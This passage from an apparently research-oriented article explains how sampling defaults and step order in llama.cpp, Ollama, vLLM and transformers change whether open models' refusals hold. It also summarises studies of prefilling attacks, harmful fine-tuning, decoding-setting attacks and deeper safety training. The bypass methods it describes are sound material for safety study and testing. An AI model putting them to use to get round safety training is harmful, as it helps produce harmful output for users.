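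The programs differ more when neither the user nor the developer supplies any values. Debian's manual page lists the defaults of the llama.cpp server, and a page on Mintlify, a documentation host, lists those of vLLM. The values for Ollama, another program for running models at home, come from a personal website's *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025). The last two columns give the calculated chance that an answer to each of two invented prompts begins with the compliant token. For prompt A, the earlier refusal example, the refusal token has a probability of 0.97 and the compliant token 0.01. For prompt B, the probabilities are 0.94 and 0.06.

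| Program | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp server | 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.1% |
| Ollama | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | off | 0 | 0 |
| vLLM | 1.0 | off | off | off | 1.0% | 6.0% |

The calculation ignores one more of Ollama's defaults, a repetition penalty of 1.1. This penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have recently appeared. It could weaken a refusal when a user asks again, because the words of the first refusal are already in the conversation and "Sure" is not. Under a formula Chen and Wang give for such penalties, a refusal token with a score of 20 would lose about 1.8 points, cutting its odds against "Sure" to about a sixth. For prompt A, that would be enough to return the compliant token to the set that top-p keeps at 0.9. Chen and Wang were studying repetition loops, and it is unknown whether the effect is common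 in real refusals.

#### A recommendation that switched off sampling

According to vLLM's documentation, its server loads the developer's file by default, though the operator can ignore the file or replace individual values. In March 2025, this default misled a user of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also accepts images, who reported that the server and vLLM's Python library behaved differently. ywang96 (2025), a vLLM developer, traced the difference to the recommended settings, which only the server had loaded. They included a top-k of 1 and a top-p of 0.001, so the server always took the most probable token, whatever temperature the user chose.

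A researcher who measured refusals at several temperatures on that server would have found that temperature had no effect, and might have concluded that the model's refusals were very stable. The same weights run in the Python library would have produced random text. To interpret such a test, a reader needs to know every active setting, including defaults the researcher left unchanged.

### The same numbers in a different order

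Two programs with the same settings can also give different results. According to Debian's manual page, llama.cpp by default truncates before it applies the temperature, while Chen and Wang report that transformers applies the temperature first.

For example, suppose two people run the same weights with top-p 0.95 and temperature 1.5, and both send prompt A. In llama.cpp, the answer always begins with the refusal token. In transformers, top-p keeps 16 tokens, including the compliant one, which begins 4.0 percent of answers.

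The result reverses at low temperatures, which developers recommend more often. With prompt B, a top-p of 0.95 and the recommended DeepSeek temperature of 0.6, transformers applies the temperature first. This raises the refusal token's probability from 0.94 to 0.99, so top-p removes the compliant token. llama.cpp applies top-p first and keeps the compliant token, because 0.94 is below the threshold. The temperature then makes that token rarer, but it still begins about 1 percent of answers. By Chen and Wang's formula, these settings guarantee that a refusal token is the only token left in transformers if its original probability is at least 0.854. In llama.cpp with top-p alone, that probability must be at least 0.95.

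Neither order of truncation and temperature scaling is safer in general. Truncating first protects a near-certain refusal when a user raises the temperature, while applying a low temperature first makes more of the model's fairly confident refusals certain.

Top-k can also shift the threshold. In llama.cpp's default order, top-k runs before top-p, and top-p rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to 1. If top-k keeps the 40 most probable tokens and their combined probability is 0.98, a refusal token's probability rises from 0.94 to 0.94/0.98, or about 0.959, and top-p at 0.95 removes all the others. Without top-k, top-p would keep at least one other token, because 0.94 is below 0.95.

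NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that generation_config.json, the usual file for passing on sampling settings, cannot specify the order of the sampling steps, so a developer cannot use it to share the order they tested. The GGUF format has a field for the order, but the field is empty in many model files, so llama.cpp uses its own order. A developer's top-p of 0.95 therefore does not fully specify which responses a user's copy can produce.

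### Users who want harmful output

Truncation gives no protection against someone who controls the software. In llama.cpp, setting top-k to 0, top-p to 1 and min-p to 0 turns all three off. A user may also turn off top-k and top-p by accident, because switching on Mirostat, another sampling method in the program, bypasses them.

Turning truncation off only restores the harmful answers that safety training failed to remove, which may be very rare. A determined user can get much more harmful text by writing the start of the model's answer or retraining the model. Experiments from 2024 show that truncation has little effect on either method.

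Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. Except where they varied the settings, they sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and a top-p of 0.6, which is much stricter than the recommendations in the first table.

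The model almost never gave a harmful answer to a plain request. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue, 42.1 percent of the results were harmful. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0 percent. Supplying these tokens is the prefilling described earlier, which bypasses truncation.

Retraining had a larger effect. Qi and colleagues trained the same chat model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before training, 1.5 percent of its answers to the test requests were harmful. After two training steps the rate was 22.4 percent, after four it was 76.4 percent, and after six it was 87.9 percent.

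A top-p of 0.6 did not prevent the retrained model from complying with harmful requests, because retraining changes which tokens are most probable. Strict truncation then helps the person who retrained the model by making it comply more consistently.

### Ordinary users

Most people who run open models are probably not looking for harmful output, and many will never change a sampling setting. Teo described his change as convenient for users who want the recommended values without adjusting anything. When users keep the defaults, truncation can still affect how often a model produces something harmful by accident.

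With default settings, prompt B never got a compliant opening in Ollama but got one 6 percent of the time in vLLM without a developer's file. These probabilities are invented, but someone who builds a chatbot on an open model makes this kind of choice by picking a program, perhaps without realising that it affects safety. Defaults also reach far more people than any advice in a model's documentation.

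Local programs offer other settings that may matter more than truncation. For models that reason before they answer, llama.cpp lets the user limit the number of reasoning tokens, and a limit of zero ends the reasoning at once. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar measure, forcing models to begin with an empty chain of thought, and it improved safety more than any other method they tried that did not require retraining. Skipping the reasoning is likely to make answers to difficult questions worse.

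Users can also weaken safety training by accident. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on harmless data to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 23.4 percent. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4 percent, and training it on school mathematics raised it to 3.3 percent. A Gemma model's rate barely changed, staying below 3 percent in all three cases.

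These rates also come from sampling at a top-p of 0.6. Someone who trains a model for a new task therefore cannot assume that the original safety results still apply, even if they keep the recommended truncation.

### Third-party hosts

Many companies run open models on their own servers and sell access through an API. Their customers don't have access to the weights, so the host decides which decoding settings customers may change, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for their own models. The developer of the weights doesn't control which settings the host allows.

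With vLLM, a host can easily set the defaults by loading the developer's recommended settings, replacing some of them, or starting with no truncation. These defaults do not by themselves stop a customer from sending a different temperature or top-p with a request. A host that wants fixed settings has to reject or overwrite the customer's values.

Two hosts may therefore offer a model under the same name with different sets of reachable responses. They may also store the parameters at different precisions, add their own instructions or screen the output with a classifier. A safety test at one host partly tests that host's choices, so the results may not apply at another.

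Even a strict host cannot keep everyone from getting a harmful answer, because anyone with the hardware can download the same weights and run them without restrictions. The host can still reduce accidental harm among its own customers. It may also hinder some deliberate misuse of very large models, since few people have the hardware to run one themselves. Hindering that misuse depends on every host applying similar limits, because customers can otherwise switch to a host without them.

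### Training beyond the first few tokens

If the user chooses the decoding settings, lasting protection has to come from the model's own next-token distributions. Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mostly changed these distributions for only the first few tokens of a response, which they called shallow safety alignment.

The Llama 2 chat model began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1 percent of 330 harmful requests. The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of them. Forcing its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut that rate to 2.1 percent, and the same change cut the Gemma base model's rate from 85.4 to 1.0 percent. A base model has already learned how a sentence with that opening usually continues, so safety training can produce refusals by teaching little more than the opening.

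They also compared the next-token distributions of the chat and base models along the text of harmful answers. The distributions differed greatly at the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They think little in training would change the later tokens' distributions. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful beginning that training could penalise.

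Shallow safety training mainly affects the opening of a response. If a harmful answer depends on a single unlikely token there, truncation can block the answer by removing that token. But nothing later in the response provides a second barrier, so a user who gets past the opening by any means has bypassed most of the safety training.

#### How they trained a deeper refusal

To extend the effect, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 chat model on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal came directly after the request. In the other half, the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal, so the model learned to switch to refusing partway through. In the resulting text, instructions can break off mid-sentence and turn into a refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests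 paired with its own earlier answers.

They then repeated Huang and colleagues' attack, which varies the decoding settings. For each request, they sampled one answer at each of 20 temperatures, 9 values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, and used a scoring program to pick the worst of the 49. The table shows the share of harmful results before and after the additional training.

| Test | Before | After |
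|---|---|---|
| Varied decoding settings, 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding settings, Huang and colleagues' requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request, 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The improvement under varied settings can be converted to a rate per try by assuming that every request and setting has the same chance of producing harm. A success rate of 54.9 percent over 49 tries then implies 1.6 percent per try, and 11.3 percent implies 0.24 percent. On Huang and colleagues' requests, the same calculation gives a drop from 3.7 to 0.02 percent. The estimated rate per try therefore falls by a factor of about 7 on the first set of requests and about 180 on the second, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on what people ask.

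The model remained about as useful after the training. On a standard comparison of answers to ordinary requests, it beat an older OpenAI model 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. Qi and colleagues tested the method on only one model. They added it after Meta had finished its own safety training, which they consider less than ideal.

#### Why depth helps at any setting

Deeper training can lower the probability of a harmful response at many steps. Suppose a shallowly trained model gives the compliant opening of prompt A a probability of 0.01 and then always continues with harmful instructions. If deeper training adds three later points, at each of which the model returns to a refusal with probability 0.96, the probability of harm falls from 0.01 to 0.01 × 0.04³, or about one in 1.6 million.

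A temperature of 2 makes both models more likely to produce harmful text, but the deeper one remains far safer. Without truncation, the shallow model's probability of harm rises about 6-fold, to 5.8 percent. In the deeper model, the chance of continuing at each later point rises from 4 to 17 percent, which brings the total probability of harm to about one in 3,500. This is about a 440-fold increase, much larger than the shallow model's, because temperature raises the chance of continuing at every later point. Real text at this temperature would also often be garbled.

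Deeper training also gives truncation more chances to remove a harmful continuation. At each of the three later points, top-p at 0.95 would remove it because the token that returns to the refusal has a probability of 0.96. This follows from the definition of top-p, but Qi and colleagues did not measure it.

Like other safety training, this method does not make harmful output impossible, and users can undo it. Qi and colleagues found that their more deeply trained model lost less of its safety after further training on harmless data, but that training on harmful data could still undo its safety training.

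A training rule that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values worked better. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the ordinary Llama 2 chat model gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time with the rule and 88.9 percent without it. The rule suits a company that trains models on its customers' data, but a person who has the weights can train without it.

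#### Later evidence

Newer models still use stock refusal phrases, but their refusals seem to depend less on them. Howard and colleagues' high-temperature test of Qwen2.5-7B supports this, because the model dropped these phrases much more often than it stopped refusing. But the comparison with Llama 2 is loose. Qi and colleagues supplied text that was already harmful, while a model that drifts from its usual opening has not necessarily begun to comply.

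In a reasoning model, the decision to refuse may come only after a long stretch of unsafe reasoning, rather than at the first token. PreSafe, the training method described earlier, moves that decision to the start of the response. This may again concentrate the protection in an early part of the response, which a user with the weights could replace.

In the search experiment described earlier, the protection from latent adversarial training largely held when the researchers changed the truncation settings. This is more relevant to open-weight models than a good result at one setting, because users can change the truncation themselves. The researchers did not test how much of the protection would remain after a user retrained the model.

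### Decoding settings in safety tests

A safety test of an open model should cover the decoding settings its users might choose, but recent tests differ in which settings they vary. Al-Kaswan and colleagues used a single setting. Larsen varied the temperature, as did Prasad and Pal. Howard and colleagues also varied it but kept one truncation method for each model. Jiang and colleagues changed top-p and top-k as well, but only on two small models.

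*Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* made the most extensive comparison of truncation settings, and it found some harmful answers that a test at the default settings alone would have missed. Many studies do not report enough for a reader to identify their settings. *The Great Pretender* found that most papers on jailbreaks leave out the temperature, and a paper that includes it would still need to report the truncation values and their order.

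Testing an open model without truncation covers all the harmful answers that stricter settings could allow. Truncation can still produce a higher failure rate, because renormalisation raises the probabilities of the tokens that remain. A tester who wants to describe ordinary use therefore also needs results at the recommended settings, in the programs people use.

With open weights, a tester can check how probable a model finds a particular answer, which hosted services now rarely allow. The Mintlify page lists an option that returns the log probabilities of tokens in the prompt, for the whole vocabulary if the tester requests it. vLLM's server limits the list to 20 tokens per position by default, but the operator can remove the limit. By default, the log probabilities are calculated before temperature and truncation are applied.

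A tester can therefore run the reachability check described earlier by putting a known harmful answer after the request in the prompt. One pass through the model is enough to check the answer under both llama.cpp's order of sampling steps and that of transformers, if the two programs compute the same probabilities from the same weights and no repetition penalty is on.
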